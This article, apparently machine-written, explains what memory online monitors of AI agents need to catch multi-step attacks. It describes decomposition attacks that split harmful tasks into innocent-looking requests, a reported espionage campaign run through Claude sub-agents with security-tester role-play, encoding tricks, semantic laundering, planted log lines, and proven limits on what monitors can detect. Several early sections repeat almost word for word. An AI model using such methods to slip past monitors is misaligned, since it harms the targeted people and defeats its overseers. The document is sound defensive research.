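# What state an online agent monitor must keep to catch multi-step attacks

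## What an online agent monitor sees and what it remembers

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by reading files, sending mail, running code or moving money. An online monitor is a separate program that follows the agent as it works and decides at each step whether to allow the next action, block it or raise an alarm. "Online" means that the monitor decides during the run, while harm can still be prevented. Reviewing the logs after the run is a different and easier task.

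The monitor reads the trace, the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor holds it, works out the state that would follow if it ran, and checks that projected state against a policy. If the policy forbids the projected state, the monitor discards it and tells the agent why. Otherwise the call runs and the projected state becomes the current one. The idea is older than language models. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce purely by watching a program execute. With agents, many actions cannot be undone, so Ray's *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) requires the decision to come before the action takes effect, based only on past actions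 and the proposed one.

Monitors differ in how much they see. A monitor that gets only the text of a command can miss what happens when the command runs a script, because the script may open files and network connections that don't appear in the text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system, recording its requests to the operating system, and keeping the results only if the policy permits them. More memory doesn't help with an action the monitor never saw, so the examples below assume that it can at least tell which file each action touched.

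Monitors can fail by missing attacks or by stopping harmless work. In the statistical theory of detecting changes in a stream of data, the second error corresponds to a false alarm, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines as an alarm raised before the change has happened. The goal is to find the method with the shortest detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm, under a limit on false alarms. Shortening the delay tends to increase false alarms. In a small example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a detector needs 60 samples to detect a change, which takes two months if samples come daily and one second if they come sixty to the second. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay, but the detector then also raises an alarm at sample 112, when nothing has changed.

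For agents, it makes sense to measure detection delay in actions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, count the attacker's turns before the monitor flags a harmful one, and treat a missed attack as a delay equal to its full length. Their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses something, while Ray's is a rate per decision. A false-alarm rate means little without its unit, because a monitor that wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps would, if its errors were independent, interrupt about 40% of harmless fifty-step sessions. (A session is one continuous interaction with an agent, after which its working context normally clears.)

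### A customer file leaves in four steps

Suppose an office agent is allowed to read the company's customer file and tidy its own working folder, and it uploads a short status report to an outside site every day. One day it reads `customers.csv`, copies it to `tmp.csv`, renames the copy `report.txt`, and uploads `report.txt`.

An agent reads a customer list, copies it, renames the copy and uploads it to somebody else's server. Each step looks acceptable when judged alone, because the agent's job requires reading the list, copying and renaming are housekeeping, and it uploads files every afternoon. A harmful course of action made up of such steps is a multi-step attack. The agent need not intend any harm, since a hidden instruction in a document could have steered it.

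Two harmless variants show where the harm sits.

| Trace | Actions, in order | Do customer data leave? |
|---|---|---|
| A | read `customers.csv`; copy `customers.csv` to `tmp.csv`; rename `tmp.csv` to `report.txt`; upload `report.txt` | Yes |
| B | upload `report.txt`; read `customers.csv`; copy `customers.csv` to `tmp.csv`; rename `tmp.csv` to `report.txt` | No |
| C | read `customers.csv`; copy `status.txt` to `tmp.csv`; rename `tmp.csv` to `report.txt`; upload `report.txt` | No |

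Trace B contains the same four actions as trace A, but the upload comes first, when the report file still contains only a report. A monitor that only counts actions gets the same counts for both. Trace C has the same kinds of action in the same order as A and differs only in which file the agent copied. A monitor that stores "read, copy, rename, upload" but not the file names cannot distinguish A from C.

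A cruder solution is to forbid all uploads once the agent has read the customer file. That stops A, but it also stops C and every other legitimate upload for the rest of the session.

If the agent in Trace B now uploads `report.txt` again, it sends out the customer data, using the same command that was harmless at the start. Sistla and colleagues use a similar case as their running example. Their agent uploads a report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and deny the second, but it can't tell them apart by looking only at the command.

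A monitor can catch a plain copy of stolen credentials by opening the file before allowing the upload. But *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a four-step theft of passwords and keys in which the third step encodes the stolen text, supposedly to protect it from corruption in transfer. By the time of the upload, the contents no longer look like credentials. A good scanner will undo common encodings but may miss an uncommon one chosen by the attacker.

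### Splitting works on real systems

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and counts roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, with a handful of confirmed break-ins. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its public summary, Anthropic estimates that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per target campaign.

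The attackers had written software that split each intrusion into separate technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking credentials or extracting data, and gave these to different Claude sub-agents. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and no sub-agent had information about the whole attack. The attackers' software kept state by tracking the attack's progress and gathering the results across sessions, but a check on any single job had no comparable state to use.

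Besides splitting up the attack, the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and Anthropic calls that role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. It is also unclear how the operators were detected. Brown and colleagues say Anthropic combined evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic writes only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Anthropic does not report how many actions the attackers took before then.

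In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) used controlled tests to isolate the effect of splitting a harmful task into smaller requests. They wrote 253 harmful tasks for agents working in a simulated company with databases, chat and code repositories. They gave each task to seven agents, first whole and then as a series of about six requests, wiping the conversation between requests as if each came from a new account.

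| Model behind the agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Fully completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

Refusing any one of the smaller requests counted as refusing the whole task, but the agents mostly refused none of them. The two strongest models refused more of the split tasks than the others did. They also completed fewer than the smaller models in their families, though Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking rather than caution.

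A refusal is the agent's own decision, and a monitor might do better. The same team therefore showed all 1,522 small requests, one at a time, to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models labeled about 97% of the requests benign. This test is much closer to what a monitor without memory faces. I see no reason to expect a more accurate classifier to solve the problem, because most of the requests are benign on their own.

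## What an online agent monitor sees and what it remembers

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to act on somebody's behalf, for example by reading files, sending mail, running code or moving money. An online monitor is a separate program that follows the agent while it works and decides at each step whether to allow the next action, block it or raise an alarm. "Online" means that the monitor decides during the run, while it can still prevent harm, which is harder than reviewing the logs afterward.

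The monitor reads the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's actions and their results. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor holds it back, predicts the state that would result, and checks that state against a policy. If the policy forbids it, the monitor discards the predicted state and tells the agent why. Otherwise the call runs and the predicted state becomes the current one. The idea predates language models, and Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce purely by watching a program execute. Many agent actions are irreversible, so *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) requires the monitor to decide before an action takes effect.

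Monitors differ in how much they see. If a monitor gets only the text of a command that runs a script, it can miss any files or network connections the script opens. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system, recording its system calls, and keeping the results only if the policy permits them. A monitor can't remember an action it never saw, so the examples below assume that it can at least tell which file each action touched.

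Monitors can fail by missing attacks or by stopping harmless work. The second error corresponds to a false alarm in the statistical theory of detecting changes in a data stream, which *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines as an alarm raised before the change happens. The theory seeks the method with the shortest detection delay, the time from the change to the alarm, under a limit on false alarms. Shortening the delay tends to increase false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives a small example in which a detector needs 60 samples to notice a change, which takes two months with daily samples and one second with sixty samples per second. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay, but the detector then also raises an alarm at sample 112, when nothing has changed.

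For agents, it makes sense to count the delay in actions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) count the attacker's turns before the monitor flags a harmful one, and they count a missed attack as its full length. Their false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses something, while Ray's is a rate per decision. A session is one continuous interaction with an agent, after which its working context normally clears. A false-alarm rate means little without its unit, because a monitor that wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps would, if its errors were independent, interrupt about 40% of harmless fifty-step sessions.

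### A customer file leaves in four steps

Suppose an office agent is allowed to read the company's customer file and tidy its own working folder, and it uploads a short status report to an outside site every day. One day it reads `customers.csv`, copies it to `tmp.csv`, renames the copy `report.txt`, and uploads `report.txt`.

A multi-step attack is a harmful course of action whose steps each look acceptable when judged alone. For example, an agent reads a customer list, copies it, renames the copy, and uploads it to somebody else's server. The agent's job requires reading the list, copying and renaming files is routine, and the agent uploads files every afternoon.

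Two harmless variants show where the harm sits.

| Trace | Actions, in order | Do customer data leave? |
|---|---|---|
| A | read `customers.csv`; copy `customers.csv` to `tmp.csv`; rename `tmp.csv` to `report.txt`; upload `report.txt` | Yes |
| B | upload `report.txt`; read `customers.csv`; copy `customers.csv` to `tmp.csv`; rename `tmp.csv` to `report.txt` | No |
| C | read `customers.csv`; copy `status.txt` to `tmp.csv`; rename `tmp.csv` to `report.txt`; upload `report.txt` | No |

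Trace B has the same four actions as trace A, but the upload comes first, when the report file still contains only a report. A monitor that only counts actions gets the same counts for both. Trace C contains the same kinds of action in the same order as A and differs only in which file the agent copied. A monitor that stores "read, copy, rename, upload" but not the file names cannot distinguish A from C.

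A cruder solution is to forbid all uploads once the agent has read the customer file. This stops A, but it also stops C and every other legitimate upload for the rest of the session.

If the agent in Trace B now repeats its upload of `report.txt`, it sends out the customer data, using the same command that was harmless at the start. Sistla and colleagues use a similar case as their running example. Their agent uploads a report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and deny the second, which it can't do by looking only at the command, because the command is the same both times.

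A monitor can catch a plain copy of stolen credentials by opening the file before allowing the upload. But *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a four-step theft of passwords and keys in which the third step encodes the stolen text, supposedly to protect it from corruption in transfer. By the time of the upload, the text no longer looks like credentials. A good scanner will undo common encodings, but an attacker can pick an uncommon one.

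### Splitting works on real systems

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation using its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It reports roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of confirmed break-ins. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter public summary, Anthropic estimates that humans stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per hacking campaign.

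The attackers' software split each intrusion into separate technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, checking credentials or extracting data, and gave these to Claude sub-agents. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and the wider purpose stayed hidden from the model. The software kept state across sessions, tracking the attack's progress and gathering the results, but a check on any single job had no comparable record to use.

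Besides splitting up the attack, the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and Anthropic calls that role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. It is also unclear how the operators were detected. Brown and colleagues say Anthropic combined evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic writes only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It does not say how many actions the operators had taken by then.

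In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) isolate the effect of splitting a harmful task into smaller requests. They built 253 harmful tasks for agents in a test environment with databases, chat and code repositories. They gave seven agents each task whole, then as a series of about six smaller requests. They wiped the conversation after each of these requests, as if the next one came from a new account.

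| Model behind the agent | Refused, whole task | Refused, split task | Fully completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

An agent counted as refusing a task if it refused any one of the smaller requests, yet the agents mostly refused none. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol refused more of the split tasks than the other agents. They also completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, though Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this mainly to overthinking.

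A refusal is the agent's own decision, and a monitor might do better. The same team therefore showed all 1,522 small requests, one at a time, to three guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. The guard models labeled about 97% of the requests benign. This test is much closer to the situation of a monitor without memory. A more accurate classifier would probably not solve the problem, because most of the requests really are benign on their own.

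The size of the drop depends on the tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues designed theirs to split cleanly into parts. When they used MT-AgentRisk, an older collection without that design, refusals fell from 54.5% to 19.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 46.0% to 24.4% for GPT-5-mini. In an earlier test on 50 agent tasks, reported in *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, GPT-4o's refusals fell from 50% to 10%. Chat models without tools behave similarly. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral questions. Across eight models, only 3.2% of the answers were outright refusals and 7.2% were partial refusals. GPT-5.2 refused outright 1.8% of the time and partially 19.2% of the time, and a partial refusal can still contain a usable fragment.

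### What counts as memory

If no single step reveals the attack, the monitor has to keep information from earlier steps. Monitor state is everything about the past that can still affect the monitor's next decision. This deliberately strict definition follows the one for agent memory in *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), which counts any part of the past that remains accessible, including external files and anything the system can look up. It excludes only information that comes from elsewhere, such as the task description. A monitor's state therefore excludes its rulebook and model weights, which are fixed before the run, but includes any log it can query. It also includes `report.txt` if the monitor opens the file before an upload, because the file system has then stored the result of the copy for the monitor.

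In one common design, a language model rereads the whole transcript after each action and returns a single suspicion score, such as 0.2. This monitor's state includes the whole transcript, because the score alone is not enough to judge the next action. For example, traces A and C may well both score 0.2 after their third step. If the next action is "upload `report.txt`", it needs blocking in A but not in C, and a monitor that had kept only the score could not tell the two traces apart. Monitors that read the growing conversation can work well, but their state grows with every step.

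A state is sufficient if it distinguishes any two histories that call for different decisions later. In the example, 0.2 is not sufficient, but "`report.txt` now holds customer data" is, at least for this one upload. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes the monitor's state as a compact representation of the trace so far. The difficulty is making it both compact and sufficient. A monitor can sometimes keep everything within one session, but not across all the users of a large provider. Brown and colleagues judge that even comparing each new request with every earlier transcript takes too much computation for live traffic.

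### Five things that give an attack away

What a monitor has to keep depends on what would reveal the attack.

Sometimes the monitor must keep track of an accumulating amount. In Ray's example, an assistant may send money, but the total sent to any one recipient in a day must not exceed a cap. Several small transfers can together exceed the cap, so the monitor needs a running total for each recipient.

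Sometimes whether an action is allowed depends on the order of steps. Ray's assistant must not send anything after the user revokes its access, so an email it could have sent earlier becomes a violation. *Agents as Software* adds that the required checks for high-impact actions must have happened in the right order. Issuing a refund before checking the customer's identity is a breach even if the customer turns out to be genuine.

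A combination of conditions can be harmful regardless of the order in which they arise. For example, an agent might have turned off logging, obtained administrator rights and opened a connection to an unknown machine, each of which may have an innocent reason. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a looser version, in which hundreds of harmless questions together reconstruct a company's organisation chart or the layout of its databases.

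In the customer-file example, the sign of an attack is that the data leaving in step four is the data the agent copied in step two. A monitor cannot always trace such links through file names. In a case Azarafrooz calls semantic laundering, a model in a later session rewrites a secret setting as neutral prose in a weekly digest, without any file being copied. In a further session, the setting leaves as an attachment to a status update.

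The last case is a pattern that recurs across accounts. Each account's entire trace is innocent on its own, so even a perfect record of one account would not reveal the pattern, and the monitor must combine evidence from several.

Real attacks mix these categories. The 2025 espionage campaign had ordered stages and ran through several accounts. Azarafrooz instead sorts 26 attack types by whether fragments accumulate, combine or get laundered. One case attacks the monitor itself. Pieces of text that are harmless in their separate sessions combine into an instruction to the model that reads them all together. How an attack is categorized also depends on which restrictions the operator can accept. An operator who can block all uploads after the customer file has been read can treat the file theft as a matter of order and store only whether that read has happened, but one who needs to allow trace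 C has to track the files.

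## How to count the memory a monitor must have

John Myhill and Anil Nerode formalized the idea of a sufficient state in the late 1950s, for machines that read a string of symbols and have to judge it correctly. Under their test, a monitor must distinguish two histories if some possible future would call for a block after one but not after the other. Otherwise, it can treat them as the same history without causing any mistakes.

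*An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) gives an example of wasted memory. A machine that reads strings of the letters a and b ends up in different states after "bab" and "abb". But whatever letters come next, the machine should either accept both strings or reject both, so it doesn't need separate states for them.

Two histories belong to the same class if the monitor should make the same decisions after both, whatever actions follow. A monitor needs exactly as many states as there are classes. With fewer states, two histories from different classes would leave the monitor in the same state, so it would make the same decisions after both, even when the actions that follow call for different ones. More states are unnecessary, because the monitor can use the classes as its states. When an action arrives, the monitor can work out the new class from the old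 class and the action, because two histories that require the same decisions for every future also do so for every future that begins with that action.

A monitor can number its states and store only the current state's number. This takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, rounded up to a whole number of bits, so four states take two bits and a thousand take ten.

### Two bits for the customer file

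We can count the memory by hand in a smaller version of the customer-file example. The agent has two working files, `tmp.csv` and `report.txt`, and neither holds customer data at the start. The agent can copy either `customers.csv` or the harmless `status.txt` to `tmp.csv`, copy `tmp.csv` to `report.txt`, and upload `report.txt`. The monitor must block an upload exactly when `report.txt` holds customer data.

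The table lists four histories and the right decision on the upload in two possible futures.

| History so far | Agent uploads `report.txt` | Agent copies `tmp.csv` to `report.txt`, then uploads it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Allow | Allow |
| Copy `customers.csv` to `tmp.csv` | Allow | Block |
| Copy `customers.csv` to `tmp.csv`, then `tmp.csv` to `report.txt` | Block | Block |
| The same two copies, then copy `status.txt` to `tmp.csv` | Block | Allow |

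All four rows differ, so there are at least four classes. There are also at most four, because only two facts matter: whether `tmp.csv` now holds customer data, and whether `report.txt` does. These facts determine the decision on an upload and, together with the next action, which of the two files will hold customer data afterward. The monitor therefore needs two bits, even after ten thousand steps. It can also discard some alarming events. If the agent copies the customer file to `tmp.csv` and then overwrites `tmp.csv` with the status file, the history belongs in the same class as an empty one.

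The memory a monitor needs depends on the rule it enforces. If the agent can fill and upload ten working files separately, any combination of them might hold customer data, so a monitor that blocks only uploads containing customer data needs ten bits, one per file. A cruder rule that forbids all uploads once the agent has read the customer file needs one bit, and a rule that forbids every upload needs none.

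*Global Coherence* (2026), which studies teams of agents acting on partial information, proves a general version of this last point. Situations that look identical to a decision-maker cause errors only if no single action is right in all of them. For a monitor, blocking is usually the cautious action, so it needs memory to avoid blocking harmless work that the operator wants to let through. When no cautious action exists, even a small shortage of memory makes the monitor much less reliable. Suppose four situations differ only in which of four mutually exclusive approvals is in force, and each calls for a different action. Two bits of memory are enough to act correctly every time, but with one bit, no method can guarantee better than a 50% chance of success in the worst situation.

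### The same count for agents

Mehrotra and colleagues apply the test to the memory an AI agent needs to finish its own task. They split the task after some step into the history so far and the remaining work. Before counting, they fix a "workload contract" that specifies which histories are possible, which inputs may still arrive, which outputs would be correct, and what the agent can look up. Two histories are equivalent if every allowed sequence of inputs requires the same outputs after both. The Execution Information Requirement is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equivalence classes. It can be applied to a monitor by treating the agent's further actions as the inputs and the monitor's decisions as the outputs.

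In their example, an agent has explored a codebase in one of six ways while looking for a timezone bug. It now only has to name the file to edit and choose between two kinds of date value. The six explorations lead to four different answers, so the agent needs two bits of memory, however much it read.

For a small task, a program can find the number by brute force. It writes out the correct outputs for every history and every future, as in the table above, and counts the distinct rows. The work grows with the number of histories times the number of futures, which soon becomes too large to compute. Mehrotra and colleagues give no figure for one of their test tasks, with sixteen earlier results and four-digit values, because it has too many cases to enumerate.

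For other tasks, the memory needed can be derived by proof, and it varies greatly with what the agent may have to report later. Suppose an agent has seen sixteen whole numbers between 0 and 9,999. If it will only have to report the largest, it needs 13.3 bits, and it would need no more after a million numbers. If it may have to report any of the sixteen, it needs 212.6 bits.

The memory requirement can also change near the end of a task. In another of their tasks, each step asks for the sum of a new number and two of the last sixteen answers, keeping only the last four digits. The agent again needs 212.6 bits for most of the run, but it needs one bit less just before the final step. Adding 5,000 to all sixteen answers changes the sum of any two by 10,000, so the last four digits stay the same. The final answer is therefore the same in both cases, and the agent no longer needs to remember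 which one holds.

If the requirement exceeds the available storage, no agent can guarantee the right output in every allowed case. If the storage is large enough, an agent can succeed, but it may still fail by storing the wrong things.

### Same access now, different access later

For permissions, the count is large, and the obvious summary, a list of who has access, is not enough. In *ResidualAuth*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that schedules a data export it is entitled to make. Before the export runs, the organization revokes the permission of the agent's manager. If the agent's own permission came only through the manager, the monitor must now stop the export. If the organization had also given the agent permission directly, the export may go ahead. A list of who had access before the revocation is the same in both cases, so the monitor cannot use it to decide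 whether to stop the export.

The model has a root, such as the organization, which always has access. There are r separate rights and N other principals, which are the people, accounts or agents that can hold them. A grant is an arrow from one principal to another, and a principal holds a right if a chain of arrows leads to it from the root. A principal can grant a right, revoke a grant it made earlier, or use the right, and each operation is valid only if the principal holds the right at that moment. Repeating a grant, or revoking one that doesn't exist, has no effect.

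Choi and colleagues call two histories equivalent if exactly the same sequences of further operations are valid after both, which is the Myhill-Nerode test again. They count the equivalence classes under different revocation rules. The counts below are for ten principals besides the root and one right.

| Rule | Number of states | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can revoke a grant | 2^10 | 10 bits |
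| Revocation removes only the named grant | 2^100 | 100 bits |
| Revocation also deletes grants made by anyone who loses access | Slightly under 2^100 | Slightly under 100 bits |
| The same, but each principal can have only one grantor at a time | About 3.6 billion | About 32 bits |

Without revocation, nobody ever loses access, so it doesn't matter where a permission came from. The monitor needs one yes-or-no entry for each of the ten principals.

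If grants can be revoked, the monitor must record each one individually. Each of the ten principals could have a grant from the root or from any of the other nine, which makes 100 possible grants. When revocation removes only the named grant, any combination of these can occur, because the root can give a principal temporary access, let it issue grants, and then withdraw the access while the issued grants remain.

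For any two combinations, there is also some sequence of later events after which the monitor must decide differently. Suppose they differ in whether Ana has made a grant to Ben. The root then gives the right to everyone except Ben, and everyone except Ana revokes any grant they have made to Ben. Ben's next attempt to use the right is valid only if Ana's grant exists. The monitor therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2^100 combinations.

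In general, the exact number of states is 2^(rN) + 1 without revocation and 2^(rN²) + 1 when grants persist. The extra state is for histories that already contain an invalid operation, which the formal monitor rejects forever. Counting this state raises the ten-principal figures to 11 and 101 bits. A service that refuses an invalid operation and continues doesn't need it.

Deleting the grants of principals who lose access saves almost no memory, because most combinations of grants leave nobody cut off. Allowing only one grantor per principal saves much more, but it rules out backup grants. For example, Ben could no longer hold grants from both the root and Ana, which would let him keep his access if either one revoked.

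### What a complete map of access leaves out

Choi and colleagues prove that a monitor can need far more state than a record, for every pair of principals, of whether a chain of grants leads from one to the other. A monitor might keep only this record to save memory, although the record already contains much more than a list of who has access.

Suppose the principals are in a line behind the root, and each one grants the right to the next, so everyone can reach everyone further down the line. Adding any set of shortcuts, which are grants that skip at least one place, doesn't change who can reach whom, because the line already connects the two ends of each shortcut.

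The first principal after the root can't receive a shortcut, since its only predecessor is the root, which already grants to it. The second can receive one, the third two, and the tenth nine. That makes 45 possible shortcuts, or N(N−1)/2 for N principals after the root. There are 2^45 ways to choose among them, about 35 trillion, and all of them produce the same map.

Yet the monitor has to tell them apart. Suppose two of them differ in one shortcut, from A to B, and every principal before B in the line except A revokes its grant to B. These revocations are all valid, because the line still connects everyone who makes them. If B then tries to use the right, it succeeds only where the shortcut exists. So a monitor that records exactly who has access still lacks 45 bits that it may need later.

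Choi and colleagues show that a randomized monitor that must never be wrong needs at least as many states as one that decides by fixed rules.

These amounts are small for a computer. A hundred bits is 13 bytes, and a system with 1,000 principals and 100 independent rights would need about 12.5 megabytes under the most demanding rule. An ordinary database can store every grant. The theorem matters for monitors that compress the history of grants and revocations, for instance into a note that Ben may export data. Such a note can be accurate and still omit information the monitor will need after the next revocation.

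The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions that the monitor can trust the identity of each principal and the record of each operation, that there are no grants at the start, and that the rights don't affect one another. The model also leaves out expiry dates and conditions, which real grants often have.

### Monitors that may sometimes be wrong

So far the monitor has had to be right every time, but Choi and colleagues also prove a limit for monitors that may make mistakes. Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides whether each of the 45 possible shortcuts exists. The monitor sees the grants and keeps a limited amount of information about them. Someone then picks one of the 45 at random and uses the revocations described above to ask the monitor whether it exists.

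The proof starts from the 45 bits of uncertainty the monitor has about the shortcuts before it stores anything. If it stores b bits, at least 45 − b bits of uncertainty remain, an average of at least 1 − b/45 per question. If the monitor gets a yes-or-no answer wrong with probability p, its uncertainty about that answer is at most h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). The average error therefore can't fall below the value of p between 0 and one half at which h(p) = 1 − b/45.

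If the monitor keeps half the bits, h(p) must be at least 0.5, which gives an error rate of at least about 11%. The minimum is 50% if it keeps nothing and about 1.3% if it keeps nine tenths. Simple methods do worse than the minimum. For example, a monitor that stores half the shortcuts exactly and guesses the rest has an error rate of about 25%.

The bound holds only if b covers everything the monitor retains, including records it can look up. Capping the length of a written summary doesn't determine b, because a short text can carry a lot of information about the grants or very little. The bound also requires that the monitor learn nothing new about the shortcuts before it answers. The monitor can't beat the bound by reasoning further over the same memory, but it can by rereading the original list of grants.

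The bound also assumes that the question is chosen at random. An attacker has no reason to do that, and one who knows which half of the shortcuts the monitor stored can always ask about the other half, so the monitor has to guess every time.

### Forgetting and never having seen

More memory helps only if the monitor has observed useful information to store. Suppose an assistant works for two clients, X and Y. In a harmless session, it reads one client's file and then writes to that client, while in an attack it writes to the other client. If each client comes up equally often, half of the reads concern X and half of the letters go to X in both kinds of session, so a monitor without memory cannot distinguish them. One bit recording whose file the assistant read is enough to catch every attack without a false alarm.

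Suppose the log contains only "read a client file" and "sent a letter", with no names. Even if the monitor keeps the entire log, it cannot determine whose file the agent read or who received the letter.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Safety Does Not Compose*, their paper on LoopHarness, a defense for agents that work through many tasks unattended. They state it for monitors that start afresh with each task, then extend it to monitors that store what they have seen. For the proof, let V be everything the monitor sees during a run, including old material that the agent's memory brings back into view. However much it stores, the monitor is a rule that assigns each possible V either an alarm or no alarm. Let E be the set of values of V that lead to an alarm.

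The detection rate is the probability that an attack produces a V in E. The per-run false-alarm rate is the probability that a harmless run produces a V in E. If attacks produce each V with the same probability as harmless runs do, the two rates are equal, so a monitor that catches 95% of such attacks also raises an alarm in 95% of harmless runs. If the monitor makes random choices, the proof includes them in V.

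The condition applies to the run as a whole. In the example with names in the log, each step looks the same in both kinds of session, but pairs of steps differ, so the theorem doesn't apply and one bit of memory is enough. Real attacks probably seldom meet the condition exactly. Wu and colleagues don't claim that even their own test attack, which spreads a harmful payload over several tasks, meets it, because the pieces may come back into view when the agent puts them together. But an attack that nearly meets the condition limits the monitor almost as much. If the probability of any set of observations differs by at most one percentage point between attacks and harmless runs, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most one point.

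Only new evidence can separate an attack from a harmless run that looks the same to the monitor. Wu and colleagues add that if some outside record always differs between attacks and harmless runs, a monitor that checks this record will make no errors. This is true almost by definition, but it helps designers decide where to look. In one of their tests, an attack and its harmless counterpart differ only in when somebody issued an authorization. Adding more monitors cannot replace new evidence, since *Global Coherence* proves that a group cannot distinguish two situations by discussion if its members' combined observations are the same in both.

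Public test data for agents have this problem. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran a rule checker over recorded agent runs. Five rules required approval before risky actions such as deleting data, moving money or sending files outside. The checker could remember an approval indefinitely, but the recordings, from the widely used AgentDojo collection, contain no approvals. Each rule therefore fired whenever a risky type of action occurred, and a list of keywords would have given the same results. On runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because harmless banking also involves moving money.

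Richer logs would help, but only if attackers can't write the entries. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a rule that checks where a payee's details came from. A single planted line defeated the simple version on 94 to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each detail to the lookup that produced it fixed this without adding false alarms. They propose twelve fields for a log to contain. *Global Coherence* proves that finding the smallest adequate set of fields is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

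### Worst cases and ordinary traffic

The number of classes determines how much memory a monitor needs to decide correctly after every history the rules allow, however unlikely. The histories that require the extra memory may hardly ever occur in ordinary work. If a company's employees rarely have two grants for the same right, a monitor that stores only current access could run there for years without an error.

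Mehrotra and colleagues call their requirement a worst-case bound and warn against using it to predict whether a particular run will fail. They estimated how much earlier information each of 3,592 runs of the coding agent OpenHands needed at its peak. After adjusting for run length and task difficulty, they found that each doubling of this amount was associated with 1.6% higher odds of failure, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.19). However, the runs were coding tasks in which nobody was trying to exploit the agent's memory.

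The average memory a monitor needs can be far below the worst case. *Computational Mechanics* groups histories into classes by what they predict about the future, and measures average memory by weighting each class by how often it occurs. Suppose the monitor in the two-file example finds both files free of customer data 97% of the time, and each of the other three classes occurs 1% of the time. Then the average is about a quarter of a bit, compared with two bits in the worst case. But the monitor may soon have something to block in the three rare classes, so a design that saves memory on them gives up most of its protection.

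Counting the classes also requires knowing the correct decisions in advance. In the permission model, a rule determines whether each use is valid. Nobody has a comparable rule for when a series of innocent questions about a network amounts to preparation for a break-in, so the classes in that case can't be counted until somebody writes one.

A monitor with enough memory can still fail. In experiments by Mehrotra and colleagues and by Choi and colleagues, language models made mistakes even when everything they needed would have fit in their memory. Too little memory, however, is a definite weakness, and an attacker can exploit it without knowing how much memory the monitor needs. The attacker only has to find two histories that the monitor confuses and one future in which the difference between them matters.

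## Running risk scores and when one number is enough

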